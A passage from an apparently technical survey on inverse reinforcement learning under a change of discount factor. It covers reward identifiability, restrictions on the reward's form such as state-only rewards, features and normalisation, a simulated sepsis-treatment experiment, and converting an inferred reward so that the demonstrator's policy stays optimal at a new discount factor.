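They then used a grid of 100 cells, each with its own reward. The agent tries to move up, down, left or right, but sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell instead. Moving right, down or left reduces the reward by 30, 20 or 10 respectively. They recovered the reward up to a constant from two demonstrators with γ = 0.9, one of which moved randomly 20% of the time and the other 40%. They could also recover it when the demonstrators had the same randomness but different discount factors.

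Adding wind made it impossible to identify the reward. At each step, a random wind in one of four directions pushes the agent one further cell. The state includes the current wind direction, an exogenous variable, which brings the number of states to 400. The inferred reward was visibly different from the true one. For the policy to remain optimal under a new distribution of winds, Rolland and colleagues needed four demonstrators, each with its own wind distribution, and adding more did not help. For a new discount factor, two demonstrators with different discount factors were enough, and the policy from the inferred reward matched the one from the true reward. Moves in a grid don't quite commute because of the walls, so the commuting condition is sufficient but not necessary.

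They obtained a similar result with a standard model of a firm's investment decisions. The state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, which the firm can't influence. With two demonstrators who faced different amounts of random variation in productivity, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification. The inferred reward still gave the right policy when the variation was at least 15 times as large.

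In all these experiments, the algorithm received the demonstrators' exact action probabilities and the exact transition function, so the results do not show that the method works on recorded behaviour. They do confirm the algebra, and they show that in structured environments a reward can transfer even when it is not identified.

### What happens with imperfect data

The rank condition doesn't measure how much the equations magnify errors in the data. In the detour example, the algorithm finds y by dividing the difference between two estimated advantages by the difference between the discount factors. Suppose the second demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.5. It takes the detour about 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the first. If the algorithm underestimates the second demonstrator's frequency by one percentage point, its estimate of y rises from 10 to almost 15.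 With a discount factor of 0.5, the same mistake raises the estimate only to 10.6. Measuring a frequency near 71% to within about one percentage point takes roughly 2,000 observed choices.

Cao and colleagues recommend checking this sensitivity by comparing the largest *singular value* of the system of equations with the second smallest. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, and a very small one means that small errors in the data cause large errors in the answer. (The smallest is always zero because of the constant.) Rolland and colleagues use the second smallest when the transition functions are estimated, because tiny errors can change the rank and make an ordinary rank test unreliable. If each estimated table is within ε of the true one, the true matrix has the required rank whenever that singular value exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount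 factor. With four actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many samples.

The algorithm also needs the demonstrators' relative noise levels. A wrong noise level only rescales the inferred reward when there is one demonstrator, but it can distort the reward when there are two. For example, if the algorithm uses twice the correct α for the second demonstrator, it computes that demonstrator's advantage as −6 instead of −3 and infers x = −14.75 and y = 17.5. The detour then appears better only for discount factors above 0.843, when the true threshold is 0.8.

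Rolland and colleagues show that the rank condition stays the same if a different strongly convex penalty replaces the entropy bonus. But the condition doesn't apply to demonstrators who always take the best action, or do so except for occasional random choices, because their behaviour doesn't show how much better the best action is. In the detour example, optimal demonstrators with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 would show only that the threshold lies between those values. A machine could rely on the inferred choice above 0.9 or below 0.5, but not at 0.7.

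Later work deals with finite data more thoroughly, but for changes in the transition function. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which two demonstrators pass the rank test, but their environments are so alike that the exact opposite of the true reward fits both almost perfectly and performs poorly in a new environment. The paper replaces the rank test with an angle between the two environments' sets of possible shaping terms. A wider angle gives a smaller bound on the error in any new environment. The bound is weak in practice because, with the usual entropy bonus, it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the effective horizon. In a windy grid, with between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each demonstrator, transfer improved as stronger winds from different directions made the environments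 less alike. The angle could also be computed for two discount factors, because the shaping terms depend on γ, but the paper gives every demonstrator the same discount factor.

Villin and colleagues let the algorithm choose the environment for each demonstration. It first tries all the available environments in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the loss from using the inferred reward after n rounds falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many environments are available. In their experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. Their tasks have a fixed number of steps and no discount factor, so the algorithm can choose which transition function the demonstrator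 faces but not how far ahead the demonstrator looks.

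## Recovering the reward by restricting its form

A designer who has only one demonstrator, or several who all discount alike, can instead restore the guarantee by assuming something about the reward itself. In the detour example, if we take the direct route's reward of 8 as given, a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 reveals only that the detour's first reward plus 0.9 times its second is 9. If the designer also knows that the first reward is zero, the second must be 10, and the inferred reward is correct at every discount factor.

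Skalse and Abate's impossibility theorem doesn't rule out recovering the reward by restricting its form, because the theorem relies on a pair of rewards that differ by shaping. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward belongs to a class in which any two rewards that differ by shaping differ only by a constant. Then at most one of the pair is in the class, and the designer can discard the other.

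This works only if the true reward is in the class. Suppose the detour's true rewards are 2 and then about 7.78, which are also worth 9 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. A designer who assumes that the first step gives no reward still infers 0 and 10, which fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. But under the true reward the detour is better above a discount factor of about 0.77, and under the inferred reward it is better only above 0.8, so the system chooses wrongly between those values. The algorithm must also search only within the class, or it may return −18 and 30 even when the designer's assumption is correct.

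### Rewards that depend only on the state

Ng and Russell's original analysis assumed that the reward depends only on the current state. This assumption would suit a doctor who cares about a patient's condition but not about the cost or discomfort of treatment.

Under this assumption, all the actions in a state have the same immediate reward, so a demonstrator can prefer one to another only because of where it leads. For a soft-optimal demonstrator and any two actions a and b,

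α log π(a | s) − α log π(b | s) = γ1 ( E[ v(s′) | a ] − E[ v(s′) | b ] )

where v is the demonstrator's value function. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy if and only if some function v satisfies all these equations. With ten states and five actions there are 40 independent comparisons and only ten unknown values, so most policies have no such explanation. The demonstrator's behaviour can therefore show that the assumption is false. For cases with no exact solution, Cao and colleagues suggest the v that comes closest in the least-squares sense, which keeps the reward's dependence on the action small.

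The restriction solves the problem in the two-room example, where a shaped reward made the agent leave room A at a discount factor of 0.8. That reward depended on both the room the agent left and the room it entered, so it isn't a state-only reward. If a noisy demonstrator's choices show that A is better by 1 at a discount factor of 0.9, the state-only reward for being in A must exceed the one for being in B by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The agent then chooses A at every positive discount factor, as it should. (The difference is 1.11 and not 1 because the true reward comes on entering the room, one step earlier. This only rescales the reward.)

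If an environment passes Rolland and colleagues' rank test for two discount factors, knowing that the reward depends only on the state is as good for recovering the reward as having a second demonstrator.

Cao and colleagues give a simpler version of the test for environments where each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. They call two states *linked* if the agent can move to either one from the same state. The demonstrator determines the reward up to a constant if and only if a chain of links connects every pair of states. The same test works with random outcomes if each state has as many independent actions as possible next states.

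Suppose a traveller can cross a river by bridge or by ferry. The ferry always follows the dock and can be reached only from there, so no link connects the ferry to any other state, and the test fails. If the true reward is zero both at the dock and on the ferry, a reward of −9 at the dock and 10 on the ferry would explain the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9, because −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0. At 0.8, the discounted sum is −1. The inferred reward then penalises taking the ferry, and a system that uses it may take the bridge when the ferry is better.

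The restriction can also be false in a way that can't be detected from the behaviour. In the detour example, the true reward isn't state-only, because the two routes out of s0 give different immediate rewards, but a state-only reward still fits the demonstrator perfectly. It gives both routes the same immediate reward and makes the reward in s1 larger than the reward in s2 by 1.11. The detour's advantage is then 1.11γ, which is 1 at a discount factor of 0.9 and so matches the data. But this advantage is positive at every other discount factor too, so at 0.7 the system takes the detour, worth 7 under the true reward, instead of the direct route, worth 8. Only one state in the example offers a real choice, so there are too few equations to detect the mistake.

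Fu, Luo and Levine used the state-only assumption in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which they introduced in 2018. The algorithm learns a reward and a potential together, combines them with the shaping formula, and keeps only the reward. Their guarantee assumes a state-only reward, actions with deterministic outcomes, and an environment that is "decomposable", which roughly means that it meets the linking condition. Cao and colleagues object that the guarantee leaves unclear exactly which actions must be available, and that on some readings its conditions are too weak. For instance, if an agent has only one action, random outcomes may link all the states, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward.

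According to Hao and colleagues, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning was meant to learn rewards that transfer to new transition functions. If an algorithm recovers the true reward up to a constant, that reward also remains correct when the discount factor changes.

### Rewards that stay the same until a deadline

A demonstrator with a deadline provides some of the same information as several demonstrators with different discount factors, because it has less future to consider as the deadline approaches. To use this information, the designer must assume that the reward for each action stays the same over time and know what the demonstrator receives at the end.

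Suppose the demonstrator in the detour example has a discount factor of 0.9 and receives nothing at the deadline. With two steps left, it can complete the detour, which is better than the direct route by 1. With one step left, it can only start the detour, which earns no reward, so the direct route is better by 8. The two-step comparison gives the sum of the detour's two rewards at a discount factor of 0.9, and the one-step comparison gives the first reward alone, so together they determine both rewards, at least relative to the others.

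Cao and colleagues give a general condition for recovering the reward up to a constant, extending a result by Kim and colleagues. Each sequence of actions gives a list of the expected discounted time the agent spends in each state before the deadline. If the agent can reach every state by the last step, its behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when there are as many linearly independent lists as states. When no action has a random outcome and the agent can stay in its starting state, it is enough for the deadline to allow one more step than the agent needs to reach the farthest state.

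This condition assumes that we know the demonstrator's exact action probabilities at every remaining time. A soft-optimal demonstrator with α = 1 and one step left would start the detour only about once in 3,000 decisions. Estimating that frequency would require very many recordings, and the designer would have to trust the soft-optimal model even for very rare mistakes.

### Rewards built from chosen features

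Many IRL algorithms assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. The designer chooses the features, and the algorithm infers only their weights. This reduces the number of unknowns and makes the reward easier to interpret.

Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to rewards that are weighted sums of d features by adding one column per feature to the matrix for two demonstrators. If some weighted sum of the features gives the same nonzero reward everywhere, the two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| + d − 1. If no weighted sum does so, they determine the reward, including the constant, if and only if the rank is 2|S| + d.

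By the same reasoning, one demonstrator is enough if no weighted sum of the features equals a shaping term, apart from a constant. With ten states, five actions and four features, there are 50 equations for 14 unknowns (ten values and four weights), so the data can contradict a poor choice of features.

Suppose the detour example describes a delivery, with 8 crates on the direct route and 10 on the detour. If the only feature is the number of crates, each crate must be worth 1 to explain an advantage of 1 at a discount factor of 0.9. The inferred reward is then correct at any other discount factor. Now add a second feature, a cost for each step of travel. If w is the value of a crate and c is the cost of a step, the detour's advantage is

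(10γ − 8)w − γc

At a discount factor of 0.9, this equals w − 0.9c, so the weights w = 1, c = 0 and the weights w = 1.9, c = 1 both explain the demonstrator's choices. The second pair makes the detour better only above a discount factor of about 0.844, but the true threshold is 0.8.

A longer list of features is more likely to cover everything the demonstrator cares about, but also more likely to allow the reward to include a shaping term. Features that measure progress need particular care. For example, giving weights of 1 to the distance covered towards a goal in a step and 1 − γ1 to the distance remaining after it produces the shaping term whose potential is minus the distance to the goal. A designer could easily choose both features for a navigation task without noticing this.

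### Fixing the average reward in each state

Hao and colleagues use a convention called *normalisation* to pick a single reward. The designer chooses an *anchor policy* μ and assumes that its average one-step reward in each state s is some number g(s). The anchor is often a single action. Economists commonly assume that doing nothing, or keeping the status quo, has a reward of zero. Hao and colleagues cite Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines as an example. If the anchor policy instead chooses all actions equally often and g is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero.

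No two rewards with the same normalisation can differ by shaping. If they did, the shaping term would have to average zero under the anchor policy in every state, so its potential would satisfy

Φ(s) = γ1 E[ Φ(s′) ]

where the next state comes from following μ. The potential that is largest in absolute value could then be no larger than γ1 times itself, so the potential would have to be zero everywhere.

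For any choice of g, including a wrong one, exactly one expected reward satisfies the normalisation and explains the demonstrator's behaviour. A normalisation therefore never conflicts with the data, although a state-only reward or a short list of features may.

In the detour example, if the anchor action at s0 is the direct route and the anchor action has zero reward in every state, then an advantage of 1 for the detour at a discount factor of 0.9 implies a reward of 1 for starting the detour and zero for everything else. Under this inferred reward, the detour is better by 1 at every discount factor, so at 0.7 the system takes it and receives 7 instead of 8.

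An exact formula shows how a wrong normalisation turns into a wrong choice. Let e(s) be the anchor policy's true average reward in state s minus the assumed one. The inferred reward then differs from the true one by shaping with the potential

Φ = (I − γ1P)⁻¹ e

where P is the table of transition probabilities under the anchor policy. In other words, Φ(s) is the total error, discounted at γ1, that would build up if the agent started in s and followed the anchor policy. In the detour example the errors are 8 at s0, 10 at s1 and 0 at s2, so the potential at s1 is 10. When the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the agent gets a false bonus of 0.2 × 10 = 2 for entering s1. This changes the detour's true advantage of −1 into an apparent advantage of 1.

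Even a small error that varies between states can produce a large potential if it persists for many steps.

### Which predictions depend on the normalisation

Economists often estimate rewards to predict what people would do under different conditions. Cao and colleagues trace the need for the true reward to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose effects depend on how much investors value trading.

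Some of these predictions are correct even if the normalisation is wrong. Suppose the demonstrator in the detour example has to pay a fee of 2 at the start of the detour, and its discount factor stays at 0.9. Under the true reward, the detour's value falls from 9 to 7, while the direct route's value stays at 8. Under the reward with a zero normalisation, the detour's value falls from 1 to −1, while the direct route's value stays at 0. The direct route is now better by 1 in both cases. The prediction is correct because the fee is known, and shaping still cancels when the same amount is subtracted from both rewards.

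A 20% tax on the payment at the end of the detour, however, reduces the true payment from 10 to 8, which lowers the detour's value to 7.2 and makes the direct route better. The normalised reward for that step is zero, so taxing it changes nothing, and the analyst wrongly predicts that the demonstrator will keep taking the detour. To predict the effect of this tax, the analyst needs to know the actual size of the reward at that step. Predicting the effect of a new discount factor requires similar information, because it changes the relative weights of rewards at different delays.

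### Estimating a normalised reward and using it elsewhere

Hao and colleagues assume the normalisation and study how well an algorithm can transfer the resulting reward with limited data. In their model, the demonstrator maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a known *reference policy*. If that policy chooses all actions equally often, their model is the usual soft-optimal one.

Their method solves two Bellman equations linked by a reward. With the demonstrator's weight on entropy set to 1, these are

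q₁(s, a) = log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) − g(s) + γ1 E[ q̄₁(s′) ]

R(s, a) = q₁(s, a) − q̄₁(s) + g(s)

q₂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ2 E[ softmax value of q₂ at s′ ]

q̄₁ is the average of q₁ under the anchor policy, and the "softmax value" is the smoothed maximum from the soft Bellman equation. The first equation uses the demonstrator's transition function and discount factor, and the third uses those of the new task. The function q₁ is an intermediate quantity for calculating the normalised reward, not the demonstrator's Q-function. The function q₂ is the soft Q-function for the new task, from which the system's policy is derived.

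The obvious approach, which Hao and colleagues call *modular*, is to estimate q₁, calculate the reward, and then keep the reward fixed while solving for q₂. If the estimate of q₁ doesn't satisfy the first equation exactly, the error carries over into the reward and then into q₂. Their *coupled* estimator solves for q₁ and q₂ together. It searches for a pair of functions that satisfy both equations, using a second pair to find the states and actions where the equations fail most badly.

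With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer. With limited data, an error in solving the first equation has a proportional effect on the modular estimate of q₂, but this direct effect cancels in the coupled estimate. Errors in estimating the two transition functions still affect both methods. Hao and colleagues also say that the coupled estimator needn't be better for every finite dataset, since it solves a larger problem.

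They prove that the regret in the new task is at most

B √(|A|κ) / ( (1 − γ2) τ √ε ) × error in q₂

where B bounds the size of the Q-values and |A| is the number of actions. The factor κ is large if the data rarely cover situations that the best policy often encounters. The weight on entropy in the new task is τ, and ε is the smallest probability that the best policy gives to any action. Their bound on the error in q₂ shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so it takes 16 times as much data from both environments to halve the guaranteed regret.

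The regret bound gets worse as γ₂ approaches 1, but it doesn't contain the difference between γ₁ and γ₂. This is because the bound measures regret against the best policy for the normalised reward. If the normalisation is wrong, the regret under the true reward can be large even when the error in q₂ is zero.

### An experiment with simulated sepsis patients

Hao and colleagues tested both estimators on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight actions, one for each combination of giving or withholding antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors. The anchor action was no treatment. The new environment had slightly different transition probabilities, and the discount factor rose from 0.95 for the demonstrator to 0.975 for the new task, which increased the effective horizon from 20 steps to 40.

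The algorithms always had 25,000 episodes of ordinary data from the new environment, but the number of demonstrated episodes varied from 2,500 to 12,500. The table gives averages over 100 runs with 2,500 demonstrated episodes each.

| Weight on entropy in the new task | Squared error in state values, modular | Squared error in state values, coupled | Regret, modular | Regret, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
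| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The coupled estimator reduced the error in the state values by 87% to 92%, but regret by only about 1% to 4%. It therefore predicted how well patients would do much more accurately, but improved the treatment policy's performance only slightly. The gap between the methods narrowed with more demonstrations. A test with a larger change in the transition probabilities gave the same pattern.

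Good performance in the new task also didn't require an accurate reward. In one variant, the coupled estimator started from the modular solution and learned corrections to it. With the lowest weight on entropy, this variant's regret was also 0.168, but the squared error in its reward was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the modular method and 4.8 for the ordinary coupled one. A designer who changed the discount factor again couldn't assume this reward would still work.

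Hao and colleagues varied the amount of data, the weight on entropy, the transition probabilities and a setting of the estimator, but every reported run used the same two discount factors, 0.95 and 0.975. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the error came from the change in discount factor. They also measured regret against the normalised reward, which makes the normalisation correct by construction.

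The simulator's numbers can illustrate the effect of a wrong normalisation. The simulator gives a reward of −1 for each step that leaves a patient with at least two abnormal vital signs. Suppose a designer assumed that giving no treatment always has a reward of zero, but an untreated patient in some state would actually stay severely ill indefinitely. The normalisation error would be −1 at every step, so the potential of that state would be −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20. Raising the discount factor to 0.975 would then add (0.95 − 0.975) × (−20) = 0.5 to the reward for entering that state. The system would behave as if severe illness were half as bad as it is, even though the inferred reward explained the doctors' decisions perfectly.

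A hospital could avoid this mistake by measuring the anchor's reward instead of assuming it. Hao and colleagues suggest making standard care the anchor policy and using past records of patients who received it. The average recorded outcome in each state then gives g(s), provided that the recorded outcome is what the doctors were trying to improve.

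## Reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour at another discount factor

Recovering the true reward requires several suitable demonstrators or a correct assumption about the reward's form. A designer who only wants a machine to do what the demonstrator does doesn't need to recover it. On this view, the fourth position, the inferred reward is a means of producing good behaviour, and the designer can choose the discount factor used with it.

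### Two standards of success

When the discount factor changes from γ1 to γ2, the designer might want the machine either to keep the demonstrator's policy, which was best at γ1, or to follow whatever policy is best for the true reward at γ2. In the detour example with γ1 = 0.9, the detour meets both standards at γ2 = 0.85. At γ2 = 0.7 the standards conflict, because the demonstrator's detour is worth 7 under the true reward and the direct route is worth 8.

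The appropriate standard depends on why the discount factor changed. If engineers lower it only to save computation or because data are scarce, the machine should keep following the policy that was optimal at γ1. But if a hospital raises it so that its system gives later outcomes more weight than its clinicians do, keeping the clinicians' policy defeats the purpose.

Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out a general guarantee that the machine will act optimally under the true reward at γ2. A designer can still reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, because any inferred reward can be rebuilt so that the same policy is best at every discount factor.

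### The advantage as a reward

Shaping at γ1 is harmless with any potential, so the designer can use the optimal value function V at γ1. The expected reward of an action then becomes

E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ1V(s′) ] − V(s) = Q⋆(s, a) − V(s)

which is the action's advantage. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. In the detour example at γ1 = 0.9, the optimal values are 9 at s0, 10 at s1 and 0 at s2. The direct route now pays 8 − 9 = −1. The detour pays 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 on its first step and 10 − 10 = 0 on its second.

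No policy can get a positive return from these rewards, whatever the discount factor. A policy that takes only optimal actions gets zero, so it is optimal at every γ2. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* for any reward whose highest value in every state is zero. The best possible return from every state is then zero, so the γ term in the Bellman equation is zero and the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward.

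At a discount factor of 0.5, a system with the advantage reward therefore still takes the detour. Under the true reward, the detour is worth only 5 and the direct route is worth 8, so the system loses 3 by exactly reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour. For the hospital, raising the discount factor by any amount would make no difference.

With the advantage reward, changing the discount factor preserves the optimal policies but can change the ranking of the others. A policy's return is the sum of the negative advantages of its mistakes, discounted at γ2. If γ2 is 0.9, a mistake with an advantage of −2 in five steps' time lowers the return by 2 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.18, which is more than a mistake with an advantage of −1 does now. If γ2 is 0.5, the later mistake lowers the return by only about 0.06. A system that can't find the best policy will therefore tolerate different mistakes at different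 discount factors.

A similar reward reproduces a soft-optimal demonstrator, including the randomness. In Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit such a demonstrator, setting v to zero everywhere leaves

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

The smoothed maximum of these rewards is α log Σ π(a | s), which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. So the soft value of every state is zero at any discount factor, and a soft-optimal agent with the same α chooses each action exactly as often as the demonstrator did. An agent without the entropy bonus might not copy even the demonstrator's most likely actions. For example, with α = 1, if the demonstrator chooses each of two actions half the time in some state, both actions have a reward of −0.69 there, so the agent has a reason to avoid that state.

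### Converting a reward to a new discount factor

The designer can get the same effect by keeping the original reward and adding one term:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + (γ1 − γ2)V(s′)

where V is again the optimal value function at γ1. To see why this works, start from the Bellman equation at γ1 and split γ1V(s′) into two parts:

Q⋆(s, a) = E[ R + γ1V(s′) ] = E[ R + (γ1 − γ2)V(s′) + γ2V(s′) ] = E[ R₂ + γ2V(s′) ]

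Since V(s′) is the maximum of Q⋆ over the next actions, the right-hand side is that of the Bellman equation for R₂ at γ2. Only one function satisfies that equation, so the optimal Q-function for the new reward at γ2 is the old Q⋆. A Boltzmann-rational agent would also behave as before, because its choices depend only on Q⋆.

To convert the detour example's rewards from 0.9 to 0.5, the designer adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the step into s1.

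| Step | True reward | Converted to γ2 = 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s2 | 8 | 8 | −1 |
| s0 to s1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| s1 to s2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the converted detour is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 and the direct route is worth 8, the same values as at 0.9.

The converted reward and the advantage reward are the same up to shaping at γ2. Shaping R₂ with V as the potential gives

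R₂ + γ2V(s′) − V(s) = R + γ1V(s′) − V(s)

and the expected value of the right-hand side is the advantage. The added term is the same remainder that causes errors when a designer optimises a shaped reward at γ2, but here its potential is the demonstrator's own value function. It makes up for exactly the future value that the change of discount factor would otherwise remove or add.

The conversion works for any reward that fits the demonstrator. Without it, the inferred rewards of −18 and 30 along the detour led to the wrong route at 0.85. The value of s1 under these rewards is 30, so the conversion adds 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 to the first step. The detour is then worth −16.5 + 0.85 × 30 = 9, and the system takes it. Shaping with Φ changes the reward but also lowers V by Φ, and the two changes cancel in the advantage. A designer who only wants to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour therefore doesn't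 need to know which candidate is the true reward.

To calculate V, the designer has to solve the decision problem at γ1, and that solution already contains the policy. The conversion therefore saves work only if the designer has an easier way to estimate V.

### Shortening the horizon with an estimated value function

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use the conversion this way for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. Their agent learns with a discount factor γ2 below the task's γ1 and receives an extra reward of (γ1 − γ2)h(s′) at each step, where h is a guess at V. The guess might come from an engineer's knowledge or from earlier recordings. Lowering the discount factor without adding this reward amounts to guessing that V is zero everywhere.

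If h equals V, the agent loses nothing by planning over the shorter horizon. If h is within ε of V in every state, apart from a constant, the optimal policy for the converted problem loses at most

((1 − γ2)/(1 − γ1))² ε

in the original one. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a factor of 100, so even a fairly good guess has a weak guarantee. In practice a rough guess can be enough if it ranks the states well. In a ten-state corridor with γ1 = 0.9, halving the discount factor with h = 0 made the agent short-sighted. When Cheng and colleagues used the values of an agent moving at random as h, the agent found the optimal policy at the lower discount factor.

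They also tested the method on simulated robots, fitting h to returns recorded from earlier policies. The method mostly learned faster than the standard algorithm, though the gain was small on one robot and the final result may have been worse on another. The agents started with a shorter horizon, and the method allows the discount factor to rise back towards γ1 as they gain experience, so that errors in h matter less. Shaping the reward with h without changing the discount factor did worse than using the original reward.

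Cheng and colleagues warn that maximising only the return from the starting state can fail at very low discount factors. At γ2 = 0, that return depends only on the agent's first action, so an algorithm that maximises it may choose poor actions afterwards, even with perfect advantages. The algorithm has to choose the best action in every state the agent will visit.

### Learned advantages with errors

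An algorithm that estimates advantages from data won't get exactly zero for the best action in every state. If the highest reward in a state comes out as 0.1, the agent can gain 0.1 each time it acts there. A reward of 0.1 at every step forever is worth 1 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10 at 0.99, so the discount factor matters again.

Knox and colleagues studied this problem in algorithms that learn from people's preferences between short recordings of behaviour. Most of these algorithms assume that people prefer the recording with the higher total reward. If people instead prefer the one with fewer and smaller mistakes, the algorithms learn advantages and treat them as rewards.

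Adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change any predicted preference between recordings of equal length, so the data don't determine their overall level. This can be serious in tasks that end, because an undiscounted agent can repeat any loop of steps with a positive total forever and never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when it shouldn't.

Knox and colleagues compared planning with the learned advantages as rewards against taking the action with the highest learned advantage. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with computer-generated preferences, the two approaches performed differently in only 75. The sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those. When they shifted the advantages so that the highest in each state was zero, the difference disappeared. They don't recommend this shift in general,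 because it could change the best policy if people do judge recordings by total reward. They also moved the highest values closer to zero by including recorded steps after a task has ended, when the agent stays where it is and gets no reward. This method doesn't require deciding how people judge recordings.

The same argument could explain a puzzling choice in the training of chat models such as ChatGPT and Sparrow. Their developers learned a reward function from human preferences and then treated each reply as a complete task, which amounts to a discount factor of zero, although a conversation has many turns. If the learned function is a reward, this ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. If it is an advantage, it already includes that effect, and zero is as good as any other discount factor. The explanation depends on people judging replies by their advantage. Knox and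 colleagues cite earlier evidence that regret describes human preferences better than total reward does, but don't claim that it always does.

### Shorter horizons and overfitting

If the discount factor is only a setting, one can choose the value that best reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. Xu and colleagues argue that the best value is often lower than the demonstrator's own discount factor, γ1. In their setup, the demonstrator always takes an optimal action under γ1, and the algorithm receives N examples, each consisting of a state and the action taken there. The algorithm infers a reward function using a discount factor γ, which is at most γ1.

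Their explanation is *overfitting*, which means matching the few available examples at the expense of other cases. A far-sighted algorithm can explain an observed action by a reward many steps away, on a route through states where the demonstrator's actions were never observed. There are many such explanations, and most may predict the wrong actions elsewhere. A short-sighted algorithm has to explain the action by nearby rewards.

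Xu and colleagues state the trade-off as a bound on the value lost by following the algorithm's policy instead of the demonstrator's, judged by the true reward at γ1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) √( ln(|S||Πγ| / δ) / 2N ) + ( 1/(1 − γ1) − 1/(1 − γ) ) Rmax

where |S| is the number of states and Πγ is the set of policies that are optimal at γ for some allowed reward. The square-root term covers errors in the inferred reward that come from having too few examples. It shrinks as N grows and increases with γ. The other term is the planning-loss bound for optimising a known reward over too short a horizon, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ1. The sum can therefore be lowest at some γ in between.

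The bound is far too loose to predict actual losses. With γ1 = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the planning term alone is 90Rmax, and no policy can lose more than 100Rmax. The term also doesn't shrink as data accumulate, although the conversion formula shows that it should. For any demonstrator, there is a reward whose best policy at γ is the demonstrator's policy at γ1. An algorithm with complete data and no restriction on the reward's form can therefore copy the demonstrator without any loss at γ = 0.9. The planning term measures the loss from optimising the true reward at γ, which the algorithm doesn't need to do.

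### Does a longer horizon allow more policies?

Xu and colleagues' explanation also relies on Πγ growing with γ. They prove that Πγ contains one policy at γ = 0 and, under mild conditions, at least |S| × (|A| − 1)^(|S|−1) policies as γ approaches 1, where |A| is the number of actions. The theorem applies to any reward function that has a single highest-reward action in each state.

Under this definition, Πγ doesn't grow with γ. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal at every discount factor if the reward is 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for all others. This reward is allowed, so Πγ contains all |A|^|S| such policies even at γ = 0.

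Πγ contains a single policy at γ = 0 only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. But Πγ then has the same size at every γ above zero. Xu and colleagues' proof that Πγ grows with γ shows why. To move a reward from γ to another discount factor γ′, they in effect subtract (1 − γ/γ′)V(s) from every reward in state s, where V is the optimal value function at γ. This is the conversion formula again, up to shaping at γ′. The subtraction preserves the optimal policy and doesn't change which action has the highest immediate reward. It also works when γ′ is lower than γ, so every policy that is possible at one positive discount factor is possible at all of them.

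The parallel result for estimated environments doesn't have this problem. Jiang and colleagues counted optimal policies while holding the reward fixed and varying only the transition function. A fixed reward can't adjust to cancel the change in γ, so the set of policies grows with γ. A shorter horizon therefore makes an agent with an estimated transition function less able to fit chance patterns in the data. The researchers also observed a similar relationship in experiments with *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well a set of policies can fit random noise in the data at hand.

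In inverse reinforcement learning, the benefit of a shorter horizon must therefore have another source, such as limits on the form of the reward or the way the algorithm chooses among rewards that fit the demonstrations.

### Experiments with few demonstrations

Xu and colleagues tested their claim on four kinds of grid world, with ten random examples of each. All had nine actions per state and a 10% chance of a random move.

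| Task | States | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 100 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 225 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 100 | 3 or 1 at an object, depending on its outer colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 100 | 1, 0 or −1, depending on distances to objects of two colours |

One of their two algorithms adapts Ng and Russell's linear-programming method, which looks for the reward that makes the demonstrated actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Its demonstrator had a discount factor of 0.99. The other algorithm adapts maximum-entropy IRL and uses a fixed number of steps instead of a discount factor. Its demonstrator looked 20 steps ahead.

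To choose γ, they set aside 20% of the demonstrations and tried 20 values between 0 and 0.99. For each value, the algorithm inferred a reward from the remaining 80% and found the best policy for that reward. They kept the γ whose policy differed from the demonstrator's actions in the fewest set-aside states. This procedure, called *cross-validation*, doesn't require knowing the demonstrator's discount factor.

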